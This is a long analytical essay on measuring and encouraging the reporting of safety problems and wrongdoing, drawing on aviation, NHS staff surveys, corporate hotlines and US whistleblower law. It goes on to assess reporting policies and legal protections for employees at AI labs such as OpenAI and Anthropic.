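If staff on a hospital ward reported 60 medication errors last year and 90 this year, patients may be in more danger, staff may have become more willing to report, or they may now be reporting slips they used to ignore. The count is the same in all three cases, but an outside reviewer could distinguish them by checking a sample of patient charts.

| | Errors found by the review | Share of those errors that staff had reported | Extra reports of trivial slips | Total reports |
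|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 200 | 30% | 0 | 60 |
| This year, if there are more errors | 300 | 30% | 0 | 90 |
| This year, if there is more trust | 200 | 45% | 0 | 90 |
| This year, if the bar is lower | 200 | 30% | 30 | 90 |

The most useful measure is the share of known errors that somebody reported, because it changes only when people become more or less willing to report. To calculate it, researchers need to learn of errors from a source that does not depend on reporting, such as hospital chart reviews or air traffic radar recordings. They can also survey people who have experienced an incident and ask whether they reported it.

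A lower bar for reporting isn't necessarily bad. The crew that missed the mountain in 1974 had a story that might have seemed too minor to pass on. But an organisation that focuses on the number of reports may get thousands of trivial ones and no more serious ones than before, so it helps to count reports by severity as well.

Aviation offers examples of each difficulty. FOCA, the Swiss regulator, recorded more cases of aircraft flying too close together in 2024, and attributed part of the rise to a new category for planes caught in another's turbulence. The number had also risen without that category. In the US, the Air Charter Safety Foundation received fewer reports through its programme in 2025. It suggested that flying might have become safer, that reports are always more common in winter, or that fewer people were taking part. Aviation International News thought the last more likely,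 because reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System had stayed high. That comparison is useful, though the two programmes draw on different groups of pilots.

Skeyes, which runs Belgian air traffic control, received 2,029 reports in 2025, about 20 times as many as 15 years earlier. Its *More reporting, reflecting a safety culture well anchored* attributes the growth to trust, and its *Safety of air traffic* page says there were no incidents in the two most serious categories that year. More reports alongside fewer serious incidents is the pattern one would hope to see, but such incidents are so rare that a country averaging one a year would have none in about 37% of years by chance.

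In the fullest example, the Danish regulator ran a safety campaign in the autumn of 2002 to stop aircraft and vehicles straying onto runways. Reported cases in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 in 2006. Christensen reads this as gradual improvement. The jump in 2003 probably came from pilots who had just learned what to report, since a safety campaign is unlikely to have made such incidents twice as common. Improvement is also a better explanation for the later fall than pilots losing interest in reporting, because the total number of Danish reports held up. The regulator had also traced the problem largely to one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, where a specific remedy could work.

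### Thirty years of NHS reform

Staff in England's National Health Service (NHS) are less confident about speaking up than they were five years ago, despite a whistleblowing law, a national office and a series of public inquiries. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 lets workers claim compensation from an employer who punishes them for reporting wrongdoing. Even with this law in place, the Mid Staffordshire trust declined to act on years of warnings from nurses, junior doctors and managers, according to Sir Robert Francis's inquiry (2013). Francis then led the *Freedom to Speak Up* review, whose recommendations resulted in a National Guardian's Office and a network of guardians whom staff can approach with a concern.

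Ercole lists the inquiries that followed. Donna Ockenden's review (2022) found a very similar pattern in the maternity services at Shrewsbury and Telford. An independent review at University Hospitals Birmingham (2023), prompted by a junior doctor's suicide, described a climate of fear in which colleagues as well as managers labelled people who raised concerns as difficult or clinically weak. When doctors or nurses spoke up, some employers also referred them to their professional regulator, which can end a career. This was common enough that the doctors' regulator commissioned a review of it.

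Senior doctors at the Countess of Chester Hospital raised the alarm about a rise in deaths among newborn babies and named a nurse, Lucy Letby. Executives sent them into mediation with her and made them apologise to her in writing. The Thirlwall Inquiry has examined how the hospital handled the matter. A jury convicted Letby of murder in 2023, and medical experts have since disputed the evidence against her. Whether or not she is guilty, the doctors' concern called for a prompt investigation, and the apology did nothing to establish why the babies had died.

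Several of these doctors had raised the concern together, so they already knew that colleagues agreed. The obstacle was what management did with it. The case is a better fit for the simpler explanation that people keep quiet because they believe nothing will be done than for the idea that each expects to stand alone.

The NHS Staff Survey gives some idea of how common that belief is. The NHS (2026) national briefing covers the autumn 2025 survey, in which about 751,000 people at 206 trusts took part.

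| Share of staff who… | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns them | 62.1% | 61.5% | 62.4% | 61.8% | 60.3% |
| are confident the organisation would address it | 49.8% | 48.7% | 50.1% | 49.5% | 47.6% |
| would feel secure raising unsafe clinical practice | 75.2% | 72.1% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 71.1% |
| are confident the organisation would address that | 59.5% | 56.8% | 56.9% | 56.8% | 55.5% |

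All four figures were at a five-year low in 2025, though the changes are small. Sampling error is negligible with so many respondents, but only 49% of invited staff took part, down from 51% the year before, and a slightly different group may have answered. The Nuffield Trust's *Generational divides stark as NHS Staff Survey shows worrying signs* (2026) described most of the survey's indicators as stable but listed falling confidence that organisations act on concerns among the worrying exceptions.

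The low level of confidence is more striking than the trend. More than half of staff do not say they are confident that the organisation would act on a concern, and every year fewer people trusted it to act than felt safe speaking up. A reform that made everyone feel safe would not fix this lack of trust.

Two other questions in the survey seem to contradict this. Among staff who had experienced harassment, bullying or abuse, the share who said they or a colleague had reported it rose from 48.9% in 2021 to 54.9% in 2025. For physical violence, it rose from 71.5% to 75.4%. Both 2025 figures were five-year highs. These rates cover only people who had something to report, so they avoid the main problem with raw counts.

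The explanation is probably who did the harassing. In 2025, 25% of staff had experienced harassment from patients or the public, 17% from colleagues and 9% from managers. Violence came almost entirely from patients and the public. Reporting a drunk visitor carries little risk, and colleagues and managers usually support the person reporting. The mix has also changed. Harassment by managers fell by about a fifth over the period, while harassment by the other groups fell by about a tenth. If staff are least likely to report managers, this would have raised the overall reporting rate a little even if staff were no more willing to report. The briefing does not break down the reporting rate by who did the harassing, which would be the most useful figure.

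By March 2025 the National Guardian's Office was asking whether progress had stalled. In *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025), it called for leaders to be held accountable for how they handle concerns and to face consequences when they do nothing. Four months later, Penny Dash's government-commissioned review of patient safety recommended closing the Office. The whistleblowing charity Protect pointed out that the government's ten-year health plan went further and would no longer require the distinct role of guardian.

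The guardians remain in place for now. In August 2025 the National Guardian's Office announced that the role would stay in the NHS Standard Contract for 2026/27, and the Office's final annual report, *Every Voice Counts* (2026), counted more than 1,500 guardians. The Office closed at the end of June 2026, as scheduled in NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026). NHS England, which runs the service, now supports the guardians and provides their training, while hospitals and other providers have taken on more responsibility for their own arrangements.

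Experts told the Health Service Journal (2026) that the takeover would have a "chilling effect" on staff. Their worry is understandable because NHS England manages the service that the concerns are about, and the FAA gave up running its own programme for a similar reason. But a separate office existed throughout the five years of falling confidence. It could train guardians and criticise trusts, but it could not make a chief executive act on a warning. NHS England has more power over trusts if it chooses to use it.

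The survey cannot show whether the guardians helped. They were already in post in 2021, and every trust had them, so there is no comparison group. Confidence might have fallen further without them.

### Company hotlines

Companies keep their reports private, so outsiders rarely see how many there are. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, obtained records of more than a million internal reports from over 900 US public companies. The records came from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for other companies. After allowing for differences such as size, they found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements and fines.

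Companies with more hotline reports later faced fewer lawsuits. If the number of reports mainly tracked wrongdoing, they should have faced more. This suggests that differences in volume between companies have more to do with willingness to report than with the amount of misconduct. Like the chart review on the ward, the lawsuits are evidence from outside the reporting system.

The study does not show that persuading staff to use a hotline will reduce a company's lawsuits. Well-run companies may have both approachable managers and fewer scandals. Employees who get a good answer inside the company also have less reason to go to a lawyer or a regulator, so it may have fewer lawsuits without having less wrongdoing. Lawsuits also depend on somebody coming forward, so they are not a fully independent measure of wrongdoing.

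A hotline may also receive few reports because people have trouble reaching it. For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes, of Harvard Business School, contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with questions about possible misconduct. At about a fifth of them he met an obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or a broken email address. The companies he could reach varied in how quickly and how fully they replied.

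Because Soltes knew exactly what he had sent, he did not have to guess whether silence meant that there was nothing to report. A survey of employees' fears would not have detected a broken hotline. A board that sees no reports coming in could call the number itself before it commissions a study of the company's culture. An employee who calls a dead number concludes that the company does not care much about reports, and she will probably tell her colleagues. That belief could persist even after the line is repaired, which anyone could do in an afternoon.

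This kind of test can check whether a report arrives and gets an answer. Testing the investigation as well would mean inventing an allegation against somebody, which would be unfair to that person and waste the investigators' time.

### Cash for reports that succeed

In laboratory experiments, paying people to report wrongdoing usually led to more reports. The US has long offered such payments in real cases. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has defrauded the government can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually between 15% and 30%. The government investigates the claim and decides whether to join the case.

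Courts in some parts of the country have interpreted the Act more generously towards whistleblowers than courts in others. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, used those differences to study the effect of the incentive. Where rewards were easier to obtain, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits. The government also spent longer investigating and joined a larger share of the cases, and a larger share ended in a settlement.

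The last two results are the most relevant to the fear that money attracts false claims. If the extra lawsuits had been mostly speculative, the government should have joined a smaller share of them. But in the laboratory work on protection, extra reports achieved little. One difference is that a whistleblower under the Act gets nothing unless the case produces money, so someone with an invented story has little to gain by filing it. Fraud against the government also leaves invoices and payment records. The result might not carry over to bullying, or to a warning about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, where there is no money to share.

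A whistleblower who sues her employer is gambling on the reward. Suppose suing would lose her $400,000 in future earnings, and a successful case would recover $5 million. A 20% share is $1 million, so before counting legal costs she needs at least a 40% chance of success to break even. The court keeps the complaint secret while the government investigates, but her name usually becomes public afterwards. If her employer retaliates, the Act entitles her to reinstatement and double back pay, though she may have to go to court to get them. Neither the reward nor this protection gives her colleagues a reason to back her, but she may not need their support if she has the invoices.

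### Who receives a report and who can suffer for it

| | Who receives the report | Who can be punished | What colleagues can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA, which has no power over the reporter | The reporter, if the act was deliberate or criminal, or fails another condition | Reports without names, and the hazards that somebody fixed |
| Denmark since 2001 | The regulator, and safety investigators at the employer | Anyone who fails to report or leaks a name | Yearly summaries, with the regulator's responses since 2004 |
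| NHS | A manager, or a guardian within the organisation | In law, an employer who retaliates; in practice, often the reporter | Survey results for each trust, but seldom what became of a concern |
| Company hotline | The company or a contractor | Depends on the company | Usually nothing |
| False Claims Act | The government and a court | The company | The lawsuit, once the secrecy ends |

Both aviation systems keep a report away from people who could use it against the person who made it, and both let that person see that somebody read it. Danish controllers get a written investigation within ten weeks when aircraft have come too close, and most of the investigators are working controllers, which makes them more credible. The NHS is unusually open in publishing each trust's level of fear and doubt from its survey. But a nurse who learns from the survey that half of her colleagues expect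 nothing to happen has good reason to keep quiet. If her trust had acted on last year's concerns, figures on what it did would be more likely to change her mind.

Reporting is also easier in aviation because most reports describe the reporter's own slip, a confusing chart or a badly placed sign. These reports don't accuse a colleague, so nobody has much reason to fight back, and one account is useful even if no one else confirms it. A nurse who says that a surgeon is dangerous is accusing a powerful colleague, and the hospital can't remove all identifying details and still investigate. NHS leaders who are urged to copy aviation can most readily adopt its reporting of near misses and equipment faults.

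Even within aviation, some groups report much more than others. Airline pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports ASRS received in February 2026, and mechanics sent 260. Mechanics may see fewer hazards, use other channels or worry more about their licences, but the counts alone don't show which of these explains the gap.

### Telling expectations apart from everything else

A nurse is more likely to report in a hospital where many other nurses do. This could be because nurses take courage from each other, because they all work for the same good manager, or because people who dislike silence moved there from somewhere worse. All three explanations predict the same records, so adding more years or hospitals doesn't distinguish between them.

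In 2021, 51% of staff at ambulance trusts felt safe to speak up, compared with 71% at community trusts, which provide care in clinics and people's homes. In 2025 the figures were 54% and 70%. The threshold model would predict lasting gaps like this between groups that face similar conditions, but ambulance crews and community staff have different managers, pressures and histories.

None of the records show how many colleagues staff think would speak up or back someone who did, which is the belief that matters most to the theory. The four NHS questions cover only staff's own sense of safety and what they expect the organisation to do. A nurse who feels unsafe may be thinking of her manager, her colleagues or both. Asking staff about their own view and other people's, as the men in Riyadh were asked, would show whether they underestimate each other.

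The aviation reforms have the opposite problem, because too much changed at once. Denmark introduced secrecy, immunity, a duty to report and new categories together. If it had given immunity to pilots a year before giving it to controllers, researchers could have estimated the effect of immunity. Isolating the effect of expectations would still have required an experiment of the kind Bicchieri recommends.

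The size of a collapse also does little to explain why it happened. Reports fell by half in Denmark after 1997 and in the Netherlands after the prosecution. Either fall could mean that half of the reporters needed others to report too, or simply that half of the incidents were embarrassing enough for the people involved to fear exposure.

Researchers could learn more from the closure of the National Guardian's Office by comparing trusts. The closure affected every trust in England on the same day, so a national fall in confidence in the next survey would be hard to interpret. But trusts now have more freedom over their own arrangements, and some will presumably give guardians less time or support than before. If confidence falls in those trusts and stays low after they restore the support, that would be some evidence that silence had begun to sustain itself. Researchers would need to record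 what each trust changed, and when, before the results come in.

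## Reporting policies and legal protection at AI labs

While an AI lab is testing a new model or using it internally before release, its staff may be the only people who can see that something is wrong. Many potentially catastrophic risks could appear at that stage, according to the Transformer article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Many of the industry's safety standards are voluntary, so the public may also depend on employees to find out whether a lab follows them.

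Much of what worries employees at AI labs is not illegal. For example, a lab may break no law by releasing a model after running only half the tests its engineers wanted. In a 2024 letter quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*, a group of lab employees wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

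This also makes colleagues' support harder to predict. Two engineers can agree on a test result and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release, whereas someone who reports invoice fraud can at least expect her colleagues to agree that fraud is wrong.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their staff

OpenAI was the first major lab to publish its reporting policy, a three-page document released in October 2024 after a public row over restrictive exit agreements. It replaced this with a 13-page version in January 2026. In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy covering only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its rules for managing dangerous capabilities in its models. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises people inside AI labs, describes the policy's terms in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

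| | OpenAI, October 2024 | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | A manager, HR, the legal team or a hotline | The same, plus Compliance, which runs the hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
| What the policy covers | Violations of law or company policy | Those, plus any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
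| Anonymous reports | Through the hotline | Through the hotline | Through a tool run by NAVEX |
| Retaliation | Banned, including against people who take part in an inquiry | Banned, including against people who help a colleague to report | Banned |
| Feedback | Case by case, for people who give their names | For misconduct, a reply within two working days and an update within 30 days; for safety concerns, notice when the review ends | No set deadlines |

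OpenAI's first policy (OpenAI, 2024) sent concerns about business decisions, such as product launches, to the team responsible for those decisions. Its replacement (OpenAI, 2026) has a separate category for AI safety concerns, including weak safeguards against known misuse and failures to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to the RSP. An employee can now formally report a danger without claiming that anyone has broken a rule.

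Under its policy, OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than misconduct. If an employee reports misconduct, an investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved. If she reports a safety concern, the Compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that the right people are already making the decision. The policy explicitly distinguishes this review from a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it.

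Suppose the engineer who saw the failed test worked at OpenAI. If she believes somebody deliberately left the result out, she may be reporting an intentional breach of safety policy, which counts as misconduct. If she knows only that the result is missing, her report might count as a safety concern. Whoever classifies the report could also determine whether anyone interviews the two colleagues who were in the room.

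A reasonable argument for the less formal process is that people disagree in good faith about risk, and investigating every disagreement as possible misconduct would make the debate more hostile. But an employee who already doubts that anyone will act may take "the right people have decided" as proof that no one will. OpenAI could reassure her by telling her which experts looked at her concern and what evidence they had.

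Anthropic's arrangement raises a question of independence. The Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the RSP, so a report that the company has broken the RSP goes first to the executive responsible for compliance. He is well placed to understand the report, but it may also embarrass him. Reports about his own conduct go to the president, another executive.

A reporting policy that covers only breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) covers less when the company relaxes the RSP. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development when certain dangers approach. An Anthropic employee who thought such a change was reckless would have no breach to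 report, because the old rule would no longer apply.

### What a company's promise is worth

AIWI warns in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that a company policy does not normally give employees rights they can enforce in court. Most US technology companies employ people "at will", so either side can end the job at any time. A ban on retaliation is therefore partly a promise, and its effect depends on whether staff believe it.

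In the earlier example, the engineer needed a 60% chance of support, or 33% if protection cut her loss without support from 6 to 2. But if she thinks the company is only 25% likely to enforce its ban on retaliation, her expected loss without support is 5, and she still needs a 56% chance of support.

OpenAI's 2026 policy improves on many company promises by counting the deliberate isolation of someone who raised a concern as retaliation. The law protecting US federal employees does not cover such isolation. The policy's definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager might still punish someone through a poor review.

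AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 policy and found that the new policy met eight of them at least partly. It welcomed the larger role for Compliance, because the legal team's job is to defend the company. But it criticised the lack of detail on how independent Compliance is from executives, and the lack of any right to appeal against the outcome.

Both versions of the policy leave employees free to report to government agencies. When OpenAI (2026) announced the second version, it said that employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. An employee who wants to warn a journalist about an unreleased model would therefore have to work out whether the law protects the disclosure, probably with a lawyer's help.

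### How the other labs compare

The Future of Life Institute scores each company's reporting policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, such as whether the policy protects contractors and how soon the company must reply. It uses public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gives 0 where it finds no information. Its figures from November 2025 can be compared with those from July 2026.

| Company | November 2025 | July 2026 |
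|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 |

The order of the top three means little. In 2026 the Institute scored OpenAI 0, down from 10 in 2025, on whether investigators can exchange messages with an anonymous reporter, although OpenAI's policy describes such a system. If the score had stayed at 10, OpenAI's average would be 5.6, almost the same as Anthropic's. Google's and Meta's scores on this point also fell from 10 to 0, so the Institute may have changed how it judged the evidence.

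Some of Meta's large rise may reflect protections it already had but had not disclosed, because it answered the Institute's survey in 2026 but not the year before. Meta also told the Institute that it was developing a new procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework. A score of 0 for DeepSeek or Z.ai likewise means only that the Institute found nothing to score.

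The Future of Life Institute's survey (2025) gives more detail about what each company lets its staff report. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said their policies explicitly covered misleading statements to regulators, outside testers or the public. OpenAI did not select that option, and xAI said its policy covered only violations of laws and regulations. The engineer's report about a missing test result would fit the policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind best. At xAI, she might first have to work out whether the omission was illegal.

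All four companies said their reporting staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. The survey did not test these claims. An evaluator could check them by asking how many such investigations each company has opened, but no lab publishes that figure.

### What staff know and believe

AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page urging labs to be more open, reports that no major lab publishes the number of reports it receives or what happened to them. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies 0 for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work. Publishing such figures is not unusual elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% released statistics on whistleblowing cases.

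Anthropic has come closest to regularly publishing data on the use of its reporting policy. It has committed to monitoring its RSP reporting policy, with internal and external reviews, and AIWI notes that it once gave some informal information on usage to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Regular publication would be more useful if it covered the outcomes of reports as well as their number. If staff read that colleagues raised 12 concerns, they learn that people report, but they would also want to know whether any of those concerns changed a decision.

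AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors at leading labs and concluded that a large share did not know about or understand their companies' reporting systems. It also found that some suspected reporting would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap. AIWI does not say how many people took part in these interviews or in its anonymous survey, or how it found them. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may well distrust their employers more than average, so the findings show that these doubts exist at labs but not how common they are.

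One survey respondent found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the company's procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". According to at least one former insider, managers were automatically notified when an employee took a training course on internal whistleblowing. If that is right, taking the course would have revealed an employee's interest in reporting before she had reported anything.

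A lab can remove that signal by requiring everyone to take the course, because attendance then reveals nothing about any individual. The garbled survey of garment workers protected people in the same way. Of the nine companies, only Meta got any credit from the Institute in 2026 for training all its staff.

AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he did not name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for labs to publish their reporting policies. Employees who heard about the letter might reasonably wonder how the company would respond if they complained themselves.

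The Institute's standard for a healthy culture includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. No lab has published results from such a survey. The NHS does publish its results, and the figure was 60% in 2025. Neither question would show whether staff expected their colleagues to support them.

### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the main US law written to protect whistleblowers at AI labs. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.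 It also protects covered employees who report that the developer has violated the Act.

Under SB 53, covered employees are those responsible for dealing with critical safety risks. The engineer would qualify if her job was to test models for such risks, but someone in the sales department who came across her test log might not. Transformer criticises SB 53 for defining employees more narrowly than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and for setting a stricter standard for what information a person can safely disclose. The narrower bill met less resistance than SB 1047. No AI company openly opposed it, and Anthropic supported it.

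A narrow definition of "covered employee" can make a report harder to confirm. The law may protect an engineer who reports wrongdoing but not a colleague who could support her account. He would have only the company's policy to rely on, and might stay silent for that reason.

SB 53 also requires an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously, and the developer must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. According to AIWI, the company must also report on whistleblowing to its officers and directors every quarter and remind employees of their rights every year. OpenAI's policy doesn't mention the monthly updates, quarterly reports or yearly reminders. OpenAI must still provide them, but an employee who relies on the policy would not know to expect a monthly update. OpenAI does appear to let all staff use its anonymous channel for these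 concerns, which goes further than the Act requires.

The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive applies to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. OpenAI's policy summarises the directive's protection, which extends to former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and people who help someone to report. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches anonymously and directly to the office.

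The Directive can even protect someone who goes to the press. She qualifies if she reported to the company or an authority and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit, which gives companies a reason to act on a report before the deadline. She also qualifies if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, or that going to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. But a danger that breaks no rule in the AI Act could still fall outside the Directive.

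The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. In May 2025, six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial summary, whistleblowers could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own manager. If the company punished them, they could get their jobs back and double their lost pay. The summary, updated in June 2026, lists no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to a committee the day it was introduced.

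Protecting people who report to a manager would fill a gap. AIWI cites a Supreme Court ruling that the Dodd-Frank Act, a US law on financial wrongdoing, does not protect people from retaliation if they report only inside their company. Yet most people report internally first. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, showing that about 75% of whistleblower award winners had done so, and that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had reported internally first.

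Those percentages would make retaliation about six times as likely for people who first reported inside the company. But they come from different groups, and award winners are a small, successful minority, so the real ratio could be very different. A higher risk for internal reporters is plausible, because an employer cannot easily punish someone for a confidential tip it never hears about. That possible risk makes it harder for employees at AI labs to decide how to report. OpenAI asks them to raise concerns internally so that it can fix problems early, while AIWI advises them to see an independent lawyer before raising anything serious internally.

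Senator Chuck Grassley, lead sponsor of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements at AI companies discourage employees from reporting wrongdoing. His office announced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written in support of the bill. A federal law would help employees outside California most, because they cannot count on that state's SB 53.

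### Thirty people who did report

Since few people have blown the whistle on AI labs, researchers have to learn mostly from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri spent 90 minutes to three hours on a typical case, using interviews, news reports and academic work.

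Beri and Baker give a range where the record was unclear. They found clear evidence of retaliation in 17 cases and could not rule it out in three more, so they put the rate of retaliation at 57–67%. Between 20% and 30% of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly. Careers suffered in about half of the cases and improved in at least 17%.

Half of the 30 whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report outside it. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, often combined with others. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous, so the true share who want anonymity is almost certainly higher.

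Beri and Baker also recorded what the whistleblowers had to overcome.

| Deterrent | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Social pressure, such as the loss of standing among colleagues | 47–77% |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |

The ranges overlap too much to rank the deterrents by importance. They also come entirely from people who reported despite the deterrents. If doubt that action will follow stops nearly everyone who feels it strongly, those people will be missing from the sample, and the doubt will look less important than it is. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only successful reports and favours famous ones. It is also small, and 73% of the cases are American.

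They nevertheless make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports about AI. These include anonymous reporting, legal protection, independent advice for people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation, and enough staff to deal with tips. The SEC's workload shows why staffing matters. It received about 25,000 tips, complaints and referrals in the 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people.

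Beri and Baker also favour paying whistleblowers a share of any fine, as the SEC does at 10–30%, and suggest that AI may need a higher share because people at leading labs have so much to lose. Suppose an employee expects to give up $3 million in pay and equity, and thinks her report has a 50% chance of succeeding. With a 30% reward, the fine would have to be $20 million for her to break even on average. Much of what worries lab employees is legal, so reporting it would produce no fine to share.

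An employee who is unsure whether a model's behaviour is dangerous, or whether the law covers it, could ask an adviser before accusing anyone. AIWI already runs Third Opinion, which lets insiders consult technical experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. Such advice may be especially useful when colleagues disagree about the risk, because an independent view gives the employee some idea of whether her concern would persuade them.

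### Which expectation each measure could change

An employee deciding whether to report has to guess whether she will suffer for it, whether anyone will act and whether her colleagues will support her. The table shows how each policy or law could affect those guesses.

| | Retaliation | Action | Colleagues' support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2026 policy | Bans it, including deliberate isolation | Deadlines for misconduct but not for safety concerns | Protects people who help a reporter |
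| Anthropic's RSP policy | Bans it | Monitoring, though no published results | Protects people who support a report |
| SB 53 | Legal protection for covered employees | Monthly updates to the reporter and quarterly reports to directors | No direct effect |
| EU Directive | Legal protection, including for former staff and contractors | Allows some people to go public if nobody acts in time | Protects people who help a reporter |
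| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Reinstatement and double back pay | No direct effect | No direct effect |

Retaliation gets by far the most attention. In Ercole's model of a hierarchy, protecting only the person who reports can fail to make her colleagues any more willing to confirm what she says. The labs have begun to extend protection to those colleagues. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave every company 0 for protecting employees who receive, investigate or support reports, but a year later it gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta between 8 and 10. A change in scoring may explain some of the increase, because OpenAI's 2024 policy already banned retaliation against people who took part in an inquiry.

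These protections do not go as far as the amnesty Ercole proposes. The company could still discipline the engineer's colleague for skipping a calibration, even if he confirmed her account.

Measures that promise action on reports mostly reach people who have already reported. A monthly update may persuade an engineer that her report was worthwhile, but her colleagues never see it. To change what other employees expect, a lab would have to tell its whole staff what it did about earlier concerns, leaving out enough detail to protect the people who raised them.

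An employee also can't learn from any of these measures how many of her colleagues would support her. A lab could find out with a two-part survey like the one in Riyadh, asking staff about support for a colleague who reported a specific kind of safety problem. If most staff would not support that colleague because they think the risk is acceptable, better protection for reporters won't resolve the disagreement about safety.

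## Dismissals, open letters and outside evaluators at AI labs

Employees at an AI lab can read its reporting policy, but they also see what happens to colleagues who criticise the company. Between 2024 and late 2026, OpenAI's staff could learn from several such cases, and people at other labs could follow most of them in the press.

### Leaving without a word

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reports that the agreements were tied to employees' shares, so people who criticised OpenAI could lose a lucrative part of their pay, including vested equity they had already earned.

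The agreements may also have misled the people who stayed. Suppose ten researchers leave in a year, eight of them because they think the company is taking too many risks. If all ten sign, their former colleagues hear no criticism, and a remaining researcher with the same doubts may think she is unusual. Bicchieri expects pluralistic ignorance under these conditions.

OpenAI withdrew the terms within days of a Vox report about them and told former employees that they would keep their vested equity, so they could now expect to criticise the company without losing their shares. Current staff learned that some former colleagues had been given a financial reason to keep quiet, and that bad publicity could change the company's terms quickly.

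In the same month, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's team for managing the risks of very powerful models, resigned. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". The NZ Herald reported that their resignations spurred other former employees to speak out. Both were prominent in Acemoglu and Jackson's sense, because everyone could see what they did. But Leike criticised the company as he left, so people could learn little from his example about what would happen if they spoke up and stayed.

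The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" followed in June 2024, with 13 signatories from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, seven of whom gave their names. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, as shown in the copy of the letter in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. Their colleagues could infer that some current staff agreed with the critics but thought it unsafe to say so openly.

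The signatories wanted labs to give up non-disparagement agreements and set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for people who went public after other routes had failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes a reply in which OpenAI mentioned its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee. Board members and the company's own safety leaders ran that committee, so OpenAI was not offering the independent route the signatories had requested.

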